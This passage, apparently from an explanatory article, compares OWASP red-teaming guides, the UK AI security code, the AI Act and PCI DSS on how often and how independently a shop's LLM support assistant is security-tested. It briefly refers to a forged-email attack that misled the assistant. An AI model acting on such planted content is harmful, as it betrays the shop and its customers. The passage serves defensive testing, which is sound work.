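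OWASP's guides give more detail on what to test. The red teaming guide starts with the model, then covers its implementation, the surrounding system and behaviour in operation. The testing guide divides its tests among the application, the model, the infrastructure and the data. Following either guide requires a tester to examine more than the wording of prompts, which should help find faults such as the forged email.

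Under the UK code, developers "shall" make sure the systems they release have been security tested, and the organisations that operate them "shall" test before deployment. The shop is both developer and operator. Using independent testers is only a "should", as is treating a major update as a new version and repeating the security tests. That recommendation covers even an ordinary support assistant, to which the AI Act's rule on substantial modification doesn't apply. The whole code is voluntary, so even a "shall" binds the shop only if it chooses to follow the code or a customer's contract requires it.

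### The older rule for payment cards

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is much more specific. It requires penetration tests at least once every 12 months and after any significant upgrade or change to the infrastructure or applications. The tester can be a qualified employee or an outside firm, but must be organisationally independent. At the shop, a security specialist in another department might qualify, but the developer who wrote the refund tool wouldn't. After the business fixes the flaws the tester found, the tester has to repeat the test to confirm the fixes.

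The standard also gives examples of significant change, including new software in the systems that handle card data, a change in how card data flows, and a change of supplier supporting those systems. If the assistant were part of that environment, changing the supplier of its model would probably require another penetration test, even if the shop thought the new model was equally safe. Under the AI Act's definition, someone would first have to judge whether the change affected compliance.

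The shop's payment company handles the card numbers, so most of the standard's requirements probably don't apply to the assistant. The same rule would also be difficult to apply to LLM applications. A yearly test would have missed most versions of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and if every reworded prompt counted as a significant change, the shop would need its auditors several times a week.
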